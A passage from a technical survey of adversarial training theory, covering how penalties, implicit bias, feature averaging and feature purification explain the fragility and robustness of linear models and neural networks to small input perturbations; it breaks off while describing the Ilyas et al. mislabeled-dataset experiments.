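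In the model with two Gaussian classes, this penalty adds a constant to every variance. If the classes are close together along a direction, that direction can influence the score only through a large weight, and the attacker's gain is proportional to that weight. For linear models, the penalty explanation and the low-variance explanation therefore describe the same effect. They can differ only in networks that compute their own features.

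### A penalty inside the loss

Weight decay, the usual way to keep weights small, adds a multiple of the weights' norm to the average loss. Adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the score before computing the loss, so the effect differs from point to point. Suppose the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)) for a signed score s, and the penalty is 5. The penalty raises the loss from 0.02 to 1.31 for a point with a score of 4, and from 0.00005 to 0.007 for a point with a score of 10. If the penalty grew slightly, the first point's loss would rise at a rate of 0.73 and the second's at 0.007, so the first point contributes about a hundred times as much to shrinking the weights. At any moment, adversarial training shrinks the weights as weight decay would with a coefficient of ε times the average of these rates. This coefficient depends on the data and changes during training, so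 researchers call the effect data-dependent regularisation.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training's penalty can fade once the model classifies the training points confidently, whereas weight decay continues to apply. If the model is too weak to fit the data, adversarial training makes the fit worse. In networks trained to classify MNIST digits, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an l1 weight decay of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its own training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but brought no benefit. They attributed this to weight decay overestimating what an attacker can do to a network with many hidden units, because no single perturbation aligns with all of their weights at once.

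*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) plays down the difference. A newly initialised model fits badly, so most points lie where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. In that region, a penalty inside the loss acts like one added outside it. At a moderate ε, this phase can last for much of training. Tuning the weight decay coefficient can also make up for the fact that weight decay does not stop on its own. This is fair for linear models, but it does not explain why weight decay did so badly on the MNIST network.

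### Regression and kernels

With squared error, we can read the dependence on the data directly from the formula. If r is the difference between a target and the model's prediction, the worst-case squared error is (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)². Multiplying out and averaging over the training points gives

mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖\* × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖w‖\*².

The middle term is a penalty on the weights whose strength is proportional to the average error, so it increases when the data are noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues used this property to show that, for l-infinity attacks, one can choose a suitable ε without knowing how noisy the data are. The lasso, which adds an l1 penalty to the squared error, has a comparable guarantee, but its coefficient must be matched to the noise. The two methods are otherwise similar. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, they produced almost indistinguishable weights as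 the strength of each method varied. Training against l2 attacks similarly resembled ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm of the weights.

Adversarial training and ridge regression differ when the model has more weights than there are data points, so that many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. For every ε up to a threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. To see why with a single data point, suppose x has length one and target 1, and the weights are ax for some number a. Against l2 attacks, adversarial training minimises (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². If ε is below 1, the minimum is at exactly a = 1, a perfect fit, and if ε is above 1, it jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression with coefficient λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero.

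For an l2 attack below the threshold, adversarial training gives the same weights as standard training, because gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, also ends at the perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the formula to kernel methods, which compute a fixed and possibly infinite list of nonlinear features from each input and fit a linear model to them. Finding the worst change to the input is intractable in general, so they let the attacker perturb the features instead. The worst-case error is then (|r| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm that the kernel assigns to the fitted function. This is an upper bound on the error under input perturbations that move the features by at most ε. With a default ε chosen without knowledge of the noise, the method often predicted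 about as well as ridge regression with a coefficient tuned by cross-validation. The bound can be loose, because an attacker who perturbs features directly can produce combinations that no input would give. The extension also does not cover features that a network might learn, because a kernel's features are fixed.

### When the penalty improves robustness

Halving all the weights leaves the decision boundary where it was, so a smaller norm does not by itself make a classifier more robust. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, worked out when the penalty moves the boundary in a useful way. In their model, the inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution centred at zero, and the label is the sign of a score computed with fixed "teacher" weights, possibly with some noise. The learner minimises the worst-case loss plus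 ordinary l2 weight decay. Tanner and colleagues let the input dimension d and the number of training examples n grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/d. In this limit, the errors no longer vary from sample to sample, and a system of eight equations in eight unknowns determines them exactly. Simulations already agreed well with the theory at d = 1,000.

The block feature model divides the inputs into blocks. Each block has its own variance and its own importance to the teacher, and the attacker can move some blocks further than others. The attacker's budget can have a different shape in training than at test time. To protect a block, the learner lets the training attacker move it further, which raises the penalty on that block's weights.

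The classifier's error under attack has two parts. The clean error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. The clean error depends only on how well the learned weights align with the teacher's. The boundary error also depends on how far the attacker can shift the score relative to the score's standard deviation. For an l2 attack this ratio is ε‖w‖₂/√(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so the boundary error is large when the classifier relies on low-variance directions, as in the model with two Gaussian classes.

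If there is only one kind of feature, adversarial training loses any advantage over standard training as the data grow (their Proposition 4.1). All directions then have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, so the ratio is the same for every set of weights. A learner can improve only by aligning better with the teacher, and standard training does that too. For any training ε, the difference between the two methods in both clean and adversarial error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α.

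Proposition 4.2 concerns two blocks with different variances and an attacker who can move both equally far. If the low-variance block already has at least as much protection relative to its variance as the other block, shifting more protection towards it lowers the boundary error and raises the clean error. When the test attack is weak enough, the boundary error falls by more than the clean error rises, so the total error falls. Protecting all directions equally, as an ordinary l2 ball does, also works well, because a perturbation of the same size does more damage to the weaker features, so the penalty falls mainly on them.

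When Tanner and colleagues concentrated the attack on directions perpendicular to the teacher's weights, training with a large enough ε eliminated the boundary error. This protection does not reduce accuracy, because weight in those directions does not help the model classify correctly. When they concentrated the attack along the teacher's weights, increasing ε improved robustness only up to a certain value and then made it worse.

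Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, describe the same distinction in terms of the dual norm. An attacker can change the answer of a linear classifier with no offset when ε‖w‖\* is at least |w·x|. If the attacker must also leave the true score unchanged, as when an altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, an l2 attack can exploit only the part of w at right angles to the true weights. A perfectly aligned classifier has no such part, so these attacks cannot change its answer. The dual-norm penalty reduces this part, but it also penalizes weight along the true direction, where an attack changes the true score as well.

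Tanner and colleagues also tested whether ordinary weight decay could replace adversarial training. They made all features alike and, for each amount of data, chose the weight decay that gave the lowest clean error. The clean error still depended on the ε used in training, so tuning the weight decay did not reproduce the effect of adversarial training. The test is narrow because they tuned for clean rather than robust accuracy, and because, by Proposition 4.1, the difference must vanish as the amount of data grows. For small ε, they found an approximate substitute, which adds penalties on the norm of the weights and on its square to the standard loss, with the norm measured in the geometry of the training attack. The coefficients depend on the points that an attack would push across the boundary. Training with these penalties gave qualitatively similar learning curves.

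### When the learner and the attacker take turns

With the formula, the learner can account for the attacker's response at every choice of weights. Networks have no such formula, and the learner and the attacker take turns. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed this alternation as a game in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Each input has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the inputs are independent given the label. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of ε, and an input counts as non-robust if |μ| is at most ε. The learner fits a support vector machine with l2 weight decay.

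Suppose the attacker and the learner each respond as well as possible to the other's last move, and consider an input with mean μ = 0.01 under an attack of ε = 0.02. If the input's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01, and the learner refits with a negative weight or none. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03, and the learner makes the weight positive again. The sign keeps flipping, and Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge when there are many such inputs and enough weight decay.

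The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. In it, the attacker shifts each non-robust input just far enough to bring its mean to zero. The input then carries no information, so the learner gives it zero weight, and no other perturbation of it would increase the loss. The learner's weights are the same in every equilibrium. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, using the formula instead of an attacker, also gives every non-robust input zero weight.

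They compared the two procedures on data with one strong feature that is right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones with the values above. The alternating procedure gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while minimising the formula gave 70% on both.

This failure depends on how much the learner changes between attacks. In an experiment on classifying handwritten 0s and 1s, a learner that took one gradient step per attack was about as robust as one that used the formula. Compared with one step, taking two steps per attack lowered robust accuracy by about ten points, and taking three lowered it by almost twenty. Adversarial training usually takes only one step per attack, the case Danskin's theorem supports. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found a similar problem even when the learner keeps all past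 adversarial examples. If the learner may choose any classifier that fits those examples, the number of rounds it needs to get the boundary a given distance from the data can be exponential in the input dimension.

### Why standard training does not find the same solution

The main difficulty for the penalty explanation arises when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. The standard logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights of a separating classifier always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible in l2 distance from the nearest training point. Charles and colleagues note that this classifier is also the most robust to l2 perturbations of the training data. Standard training therefore approaches the most robust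 solution even without an attacker.

For a classifier with no offset, yf(x)/‖w‖\* is a point's distance from the boundary in the attacker's norm, with a negative sign on the wrong side. The signed score after the attack is therefore ‖w‖\* × (distance − ε). If every point's distance exceeds ε, scaling up the weights drives even the worst-case loss to zero, so the penalty does not keep the weights small. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that with an l2 ball and an ε below the largest possible margin, adversarial training converges to the same direction as standard training. The weights settle at finite values only when ε exceeds that margin, and adversarial training is then equivalent to standard training with an explicit penalty on the norm.

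One possible explanation is that standard training converges to a robust classifier too slowly. After T steps, its error in direction shrinks like 1/log T, while the error of adversarial training can shrink like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and those factors, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 400 steps at the faster rate and about 485 million at the slower one. With the exponential loss that Li and colleagues analysed, the attack multiplies the loss by e^(ε‖w‖), so the gradients stay large for longer and the weights grow faster. But the fast rate requires an ε just below the largest possible margin, which the learner does not know in advance. Li and colleagues also note that normalised gradient descent, which rescales each step, reaches a similar rate without an attacker. This suggests that the speed-up has more to do with step size than with robustness.

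The objection fails for an l-infinity ball because standard training still maximises the l2 margin, while the attacker's changes are measured in the l-infinity norm. For example, suppose a single training point has one input of 2 and 10,000 inputs of 0.01. The maximum-margin classifier uses all of them and puts its boundary at an l2 distance of 2.24, but an attacker can reach that boundary by changing each input by only 0.049. A classifier that uses only the large input has a slightly smaller l2 margin of 2, but the attacker must change that input by 2 to reach the boundary. Adversarial training with any ε from 0.01 up to 2 converges to this second classifier.

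Li and colleagues needed step sizes exponentially small in the dimension to prove that the two methods converge to different directions under l-infinity attacks. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved the same for any constant step size, so the difference doesn't depend on unrealistically small steps. In standard logistic regression, a suitably large step size makes the loss after T steps fall like 1/T² instead of 1/T, and after some point the loss falls at every step. They showed that adversarial training has neither guarantee by constructing, for any T, a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size, and on which the loss rises infinitely often. Their dataset is a single point like the one above, with one large input and a huge number of tiny ones. The weights on the tiny inputs keep overshooting zero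 and changing sign, much as in the game of Balcan and colleagues, and together they outweigh the progress on the large input.

With an l2 ball, the objection still stands for separable data. It doesn't apply to the two Gaussian classes because they overlap, so standard training settles on finite weights that favour the narrow direction. Image networks, however, usually fit their training data perfectly and are still fragile under l2 attacks. Slow convergence might contribute, but a network's weights also determine its features, and Li and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a proper definition of margin for networks. Feng and Paudice's experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the two kinds of training behave differently in networks even under l2 attacks. They tracked the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature with respect to the weights. Under standard training,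 sharpness usually rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size, whereas under adversarial training it rose and then drifted downwards. Small random perturbations of the loss did not produce this drift.

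## What has been proved about networks that learn their own features

On separable data, standard training moves a linear classifier toward the boundary furthest from the training points in l2 distance. Standard training of a network also increases a margin, but this margin is the network's score relative to the size of its weights, so it can be large even when the boundary is close to the data.

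Most of the proofs concern two-layer ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron multiplies the input by a weight vector, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer adds some of the neurons' outputs and subtracts others, and the sign of the total determines the predicted class. Unlike kernel methods, these networks can learn which directions their neurons respond to.

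### Why standard training blends features together

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster's centre lies at distance √d from the origin, the directions to the centres are nearly at right angles, and points scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster.

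A robust network exists for these data. It has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron's output at zero unless the input comes from its cluster, and only a perturbation longer than √d/8 can change the network's classification. Frei and colleagues proved that standard training, once it reaches a low loss, converges instead to a network that classifies new inputs correctly, but for almost all of them a perturbation of length about √(d/k) can change the classification. The result holds for any width, so adding neurons doesn't help.

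Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, with centres of length 100 at right angles to each other. In the robust network, let each neuron's threshold lie halfway to its centre. To turn off one neuron and activate one for the other class, the attacker must move an input 50 units back along its own centre's direction and 50 units along the direction of a centre in the other class, a total distance of 71. The network that standard training approaches behaves as if it had only two neurons, one pointing along the sum of the positive centres and one along the sum of the negative centres. A perturbation of length 10 can move an input from a positive cluster 1 unit away from each positive centre's direction and 1 unit along each negative centre's direction. The positive neuron sums 50 small decreases and the negative neuron sums 50 small increases, which is enough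 to make their outputs equal.

The fragile network has much smaller weights. Earlier theorems show that once a network of this kind fits its training points well enough, further training turns the weights towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising their squared length while keeping every signed score at or above 1. In the example, the weights of a network with one neuron per cluster need about seven times the squared length of those in the fragile two-neuron network, even before adding the thresholds that make the larger network robust.

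Inputs of the same class also vary little along the blended direction. All 50 clusters of a class lie at distance 10 from the midpoint along it, and the inputs of that class have a standard deviation of at most 1, compared with about 14 along directions that separate clusters of the same class. As in the Gaussian model, standard training relies on a low-variance direction that the attacker can reverse, but here doing so doesn't improve accuracy, since the robust network is just as accurate.

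The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and the class of the input, so it works on nearly every input and on every network that training might converge to. This is consistent with observations of real networks, where a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved an earlier version for attacks on the training points, which required those points to be nearly at right angles to one another.

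In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent step by step and proved that every neuron's weights end up close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The proof assumes very small initial weights and a dimension of at least a constant times k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion, but they saw the same averaging in a simulation with that many clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

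Li, Pan and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require adversarial training. If each point is labeled with its cluster, standard training gives each cluster its own neurons, and the resulting two-class classifier is about as robust as any classifier can be. To test this on CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five. A network trained on the ten original labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than one trained only on the group labels. But finer labels can't be enough on their own, because ordinary ten-class networks are still extremely fragile.

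Changing the neurons can also produce a robust classifier. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, multiplied each neuron's output by a power of the cosine between its weights and the input. In the example with 50 clusters per class, a neuron that points along the sum of a class's centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each centre, so multiplying by the squared cosine divides its output there by 50. A neuron that points at a single centre has a cosine of 1 at that centre, so its output there is unchanged. Min and Vidal proved that the classifier with one neuron per centre is robust and conjectured that training would find it. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Min and Vidal have since proved a result of this kind.

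In these models, the fragility comes from the combination of labels, neurons and gradient descent, and changing either the labels or the neurons removes it on the same inputs. The theorems do not cover adversarial training, so they leave open whether adversarial training would separate the clusters.

Even when standard training converges to a robust boundary, it can do so as slowly in a network as in a linear classifier. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a network of two neurons with two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Once the network classifies both points correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent converges to that boundary from almost every starting point, but the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln(t). In about a tenth of successful runs, the distance is roughly 1/ln(ηt) or more, where η is the step size.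 Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 after e¹⁰/η steps and to 0.01 only after e¹⁰⁰/η steps, more than any computer could carry out. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster. But a boundary at 0.1 is still 0.9 away from the nearer training point. Slow convergence explains why standard training misses the last few per cent of the margin, but this example gives no reason to think that it explains the near-total fragility of image networks.

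### How a small impurity makes a feature fragile

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a setting where standard training learns almost the right features, rather than the wrong ones it learns in the cluster model. Each input combines a few directions from a long fixed list, called a dictionary, much as a patch of an image might combine a few of many possible edges. In symbols, x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d directions at right angles to one another, z is a list of d coefficients of which only about k are non-zero, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights of similar size.

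By their Theorem 5.2, after standard training many neurons have weights of roughly the form

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) × (the sum of all the other directions, each with the sign that favours the positive class).

Mⱼ is a pure feature, a single direction from the dictionary. Allen-Zhu and Li call the rest of the neuron's weights a dense mixture because it contains a little of every direction. A natural input contains only a few directions, so it barely activates the mixture, but an attacker can activate it strongly by adding a little of every direction at once.

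For example, a dictionary might have 10,000 directions, with each input having 25 active coefficients of ±0.2 and therefore length 1. Suppose also that positive coefficients always count towards the positive class. The mixture, scaled to length 1, then has a component of 0.01 along every direction. Its inner product with an input is a sum of 25 terms of ±0.002, so it is typically about 0.01 and never more than 0.05. A perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture changes this inner product by 0.2, but changes each coefficient by only 0.002.

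Now suppose a network has one neuron per direction, and each neuron passes on only the part of its response, positive or negative, that exceeds a threshold of 0.1 in magnitude. The input has 15 positive and 10 negative coefficients, so the correct answer is positive. The attacker uses the perturbation of length 0.2.

| Neurons | Output on the clean input | Output after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pure features | 0.50 | 0.45 |
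| Features with a dense mixture | 0.56 | −0.74 |

With k/d = 0.0025, the mixture adds only about 0.0025 to each neuron's response on the clean input. Under attack, it lowers each response by 0.05, and summed over the 25 active neurons, these reductions exceed the signal. The thresholds keep the other 9,975 neurons inactive in every case. The weight vector of a neuron with the mixture points in nearly the same direction as that of a pure neuron (cosine similarity 0.97).

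Gradient descent builds up the mixture because each update adds to a neuron's weights an average of the inputs that activate it, with a plus sign for the positive class and a minus sign for the negative. The label is by definition the sign of the weighted sum of coefficients, so every one of these inputs pushes the weights in the mixture's direction, if only slightly. Gradient descent follows this local correlation even if the data are so noisy that the mixture would be useless as a classifier on its own. Training on clean inputs then does almost nothing to remove the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li note that it would build up even if training started from pure features. They proved that the resulting network has near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, and that neither weight decay nor unlimited data prevents this.

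A neuron's random initial weights determine which direction it learns, but they don't affect the mixture, so the attack again transfers between networks.

The low-variance explanation is harder to apply to this model. In the worked example, the coefficient along each dictionary direction and the inner product with the mixture both have a variance of 0.0001, so variance doesn't distinguish robust directions from fragile ones, except that it is somewhat smaller along the mixture within each class. Their distributions have different shapes. A single coefficient is nearly always zero and occasionally ±0.2, so a threshold can filter out small changes without losing the signal. The inner product with the mixture is nearly always small but rarely zero, so any threshold that blocks the attack would also block the signal.

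Adversarial training removes the mixture. Theorem 5.3 of Allen-Zhu and Li covers a network that has already had standard training and is then trained further on attacked inputs. The network becomes robust to every l2 perturbation up to a length slightly below 1/√k, which is close to the best any classifier could achieve. The squared change in the weights is a vanishing share of their total squared length. In the theorem, training against an attack that takes a single gradient step is enough, but on CIFAR-10, training against a single large step gave no robustness to PGD.

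Allen-Zhu and Li also build in the thresholds by raising the biases on a fixed schedule instead of letting gradient descent learn them, although they say their analysis extends to learned biases when the noise is large. Without thresholds, the network would be a fragile linear classifier even if its neurons were pure. The theorem therefore explains how adversarial training cleans the features of a network that already ignores weak signals, but explains less about how a network comes to ignore them.

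### Purification in AlexNet and ResNet-34

To look for the same pattern in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet and ResNet-34, two standard image networks, on CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after standard training, and after further adversarial training. If adversarial training purifies features, they suggest, the trained weights should have little in common with the initial ones (a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2), but the weights before and after adversarial training should be close (at least about 0.8). They report that most neurons fit this pattern. ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy after standard training, and over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy after adversarial training.

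A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a small change than it may seem, because 36% of the squared length of one vector is then perpendicular to the other. Allen-Zhu and Li also made high similarity more likely by stopping the adversarial phase as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier adversarially trained network. They explain that with longer training, neurons might change too much or even swap places.

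Other measurements support the idea more directly. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt 100 images as weighted sums of features and found that they needed fewer features from adversarially trained networks than from standard ones. When they rebuilt adversarial perturbations the same way, those that fooled standard networks required many features, as the model predicts for an attack on a dense mixture. Those that fooled robust networks required fewer and looked more like parts of real images. This fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations, because any method that makes a network ignore scattered, low-level changes would force an attacker to make more concentrated ones.

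In the ResNet-34 experiment, the early layers were also frozen at weights from adversarial training, and the later layers were then given standard training. Robust accuracy was still 0%. If mixtures are the cause, they can form in any layer, even when the layers below it have robust features.

Adversarial training performs about equally well whether it starts from random weights or from a network that has already had standard training. Against an l-infinity attack at 8/255, ResNet-34 reached 45.7% robust accuracy from random weights and 46.0% from weights from standard training. The theorem's unusual starting point, a network with standard training, is therefore harmless in practice, though similar accuracy doesn't show that the two resulting networks have the same features.

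### What a model with fixed features cannot do

In the sparse-coding model, robustness also depends heavily on learning features or on having the right thresholds. Even without noise, when a linear classifier can label every clean input correctly, an l2 perturbation of length about 1/√d makes any linear classifier misclassify most inputs. In the example this length is about 0.01, one-twentieth of the 0.2 that the network of pure neurons withstands. Penalizing the weights can't close that gap, because no choice of weights makes a linear classifier robust.

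Allen-Zhu and Li proved that two richer models, polynomials of any constant degree and the neural tangent kernel, also fail. The neural tangent kernel approximates a wide network by freezing its neurons' on-off patterns at their random initial state, so that training adjusts only a linear combination of fixed features. On sufficiently sparse data, under an l-infinity attack of size 1/k¹⁰⁰, any such model does no better than chance, whereas an adversarially trained network with learned features withstands attacks of size about 1/k^1.76. Intuitively, these models can't set small signals to zero while passing large ones through.

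The bound applies to a setting far from practice. With a budget of 1/k¹⁰⁰, the dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰⁰, because in fewer dimensions a simple linear classifier would withstand the attack. For k = 25 active directions, that is more than 10¹³⁹ dimensions. The bound proves that a network can be robust with learned features where it would do little better than guess without them, but not that this happens for photographs. It does rule out a general theory in which adversarial training only reweights a network's initial features.

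### When weak features outnumber strong ones

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models robust and non-robust features as separate parts of the data. An input consists of many patches, like the small regions of an image that a convolutional network scans. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, and each patch contains one of the two plus noise. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches, while the non-robust feature, like the texture of its fur, is weak but appears in most. The attacker can cancel the weak feature in a patch but can only shrink the strong one.

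The network applies learned filters to each patch. While a filter's response is small, its output grows with the cube of the response. Early in training, the filter's weight on a feature therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of that weight times the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over all patches. The feature with the larger sum gains weight faster, and its lead widens because larger weights grow faster.

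Suppose an image has one robust patch of strength 4 and 99 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 64 and 99, so the non-robust feature grows faster. If a filter starts with equal small weights on both features, its weight on the robust feature has less than tripled by the time its weight on the non-robust feature becomes large. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the loss approaches zero, and learning nearly stops. If an attacker reduces every patch's strength by 1, the sums become 27 and 0, so only the robust feature can grow.

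Li and Li proved that standard training from random weights gives their network near-perfect clean accuracy using mainly the non-robust features, and that an attacker can fool this network on almost every input by replacing these features with those of another class (Theorem 4.3). They also proved that adversarial training from random weights gives near-perfect robust accuracy using the robust features (Theorem 4.4).

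In adversarial training, the non-robust features grow first, as in standard training, because the attacks are computed from the network's own gradient, which is too small at the start to produce a strong attack. Once the network relies on these features enough, the attack cancels them and they stop growing. The robust features then catch up and overtake them. In a simulation with one patch of strength 2 and fifteen of strength 1, the network reached perfect clean accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero. Robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 rounds.

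This mechanism fits the rule from the Gaussian model, since the attacker's reach is at least the strength of the weak feature. The theorems also explain why standard training neglects the robust feature instead of using both. But the result depends on the weak features having the larger cubed total, which Li and Li assume. If the strong patch had strength 5, its total would be 125, and standard training would learn the robust feature first. The theorems therefore explain the fragility of image networks only if real images meet this assumption.

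They looked for evidence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset they built two altered versions by optimising new images to match the originals' internal representations in a trained network. They used a standard network for the first version, which they treated as containing non-robust features, and an adversarially trained network for the second, which they treated as containing robust ones. They then trained new networks on the original images and tracked their accuracy on both versions. Under standard training, the networks mostly learned to classify the non-robust version. Adversarial training limited accuracy on that version and raised it on the robust one. The results agree with the theorems on all three datasets, but the test is partly circular because it defines non-robust features as whatever a standard network represents.

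### A robust solution that needs no special features

For vision transformers, a robust solution may even be simpler than the standard one. These networks cut an image into patches and weight each patch using a mechanism called attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified vision transformer on images with one informative patch, whose signal has length μ, and several noise patches. The attacker can move every patch by up to τ.

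If τ is below about μ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, adversarial training follows nearly the same path as standard training, and the network learns to attend to the informative patch. If τ is between that threshold and a constant multiple of μ, the attack cancels the updates from which the network would learn to distinguish signal from noise. Attention then stays almost uniform, and the network behaves like a linear model. It still becomes robust if the signal is strong enough and there is enough data, but it learns more slowly. If τ is larger still, the network's error on new images becomes substantial.

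The linear model succeeds here because the signal is strong and always in the same direction for a given class, unlike the scattered coefficients of sparse coding. Whether robustness requires non-linear features therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. The proof shows that adversarial training can work in a transformer, but it does not explain why standard training fails. For the smaller attacks, standard training would reach nearly the same network, so the proof gives no reason to prefer adversarial training.

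### Whether adversarial training cleans features or replaces them

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that adversarial training mostly purifies a small part of each feature, and that it neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. In Li and Li's model, it instead suppresses one set of features and strengthens another. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because a filter that responds to both kinds of feature could count as a robust feature with a large impurity.

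The theories still differ in how far the weights should move during adversarial training. In the sparse-coding example, a neuron that contains a mixture of features has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its purified version. In the patch model, a filter would have to turn from a non-robust feature to a robust one at right angles to it, so the similarity should be close to zero. In the cluster example, the similarity is 0.14 for a neuron that turns from the sum of 50 centres to one of them. The measurements on AlexNet and ResNet-34 are much closer to purification than to either alternative. But those networks began adversarial training with weights from standard training and stopped early, whereas the theorems of Li and Li start from random weights. When a robust network is trained from random weights, there is no obvious way to match its neurons with those of a standard network, so the same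 comparison can't be made.

The thresholding filters in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues look more like replacement. They work like the thresholds in the sparse-coding network, with single pixels as the dictionary elements. Suppose a digit has 600 background pixels with value 0 and the attacker can raise each by 0.3. The attacker can then shift the output of a linear neuron that sums these pixels by 180, but a filter with a threshold of 0.3 still outputs zero for each pixel.

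But thresholds alone were not enough. The network with hand-built filters had no robustness to PGD without adversarial training. The attacker could still dim bright pixels and change grey ones at the edges of strokes, and standard training did not discourage the later layers from relying on such changes. As in the ResNet-34 experiment with frozen layers, robust early features did not make the later layers robust.

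## Experiments that change the training data

The theorems about learned features concern synthetic data, and several assume that inputs contain weak patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. To find out whether photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues, in the same paper as their Gaussian model, built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, ran standard training on each, and tested the resulting networks on the original test photographs.

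### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, they classify features by how well they agree with the label:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations.
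- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the worked example with two Gaussian classes, the narrow direction has class centres at ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01 within each class, so its variance over all the data is 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05. Dividing the coordinate by its standard deviation, 0.224, gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.2/0.224 = 0.89. An attacker with ε = 0.25 lowers the usefulness to (0.2 − 0.25)/0.224 = −0.22, so the feature is non-robust. The wide direction has a usefulness of 0.71 but still has 0.53 under the same attack, so it is robust.

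The definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can satisfy it. Suppose one input s always equals the label, and another input u is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.001. The feature s + 100u agrees with the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who changes u by 0.02 can change the feature by 2 and reverse its sign. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset contains non-robust features.

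Ilyas and colleagues accept that Goh's construction fits their definition, but argue that their experiments rule it out. An attack on s + 100u would mostly change u, and a network trained on the attacked inputs would learn nothing it could use on new ones. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

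Two of the altered datasets consist entirely of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues built them as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. In the random set, t is any of the ten classes with equal probability. In the fixed set, t is always the class after the true one on the list, so every dog gets the label "frog".
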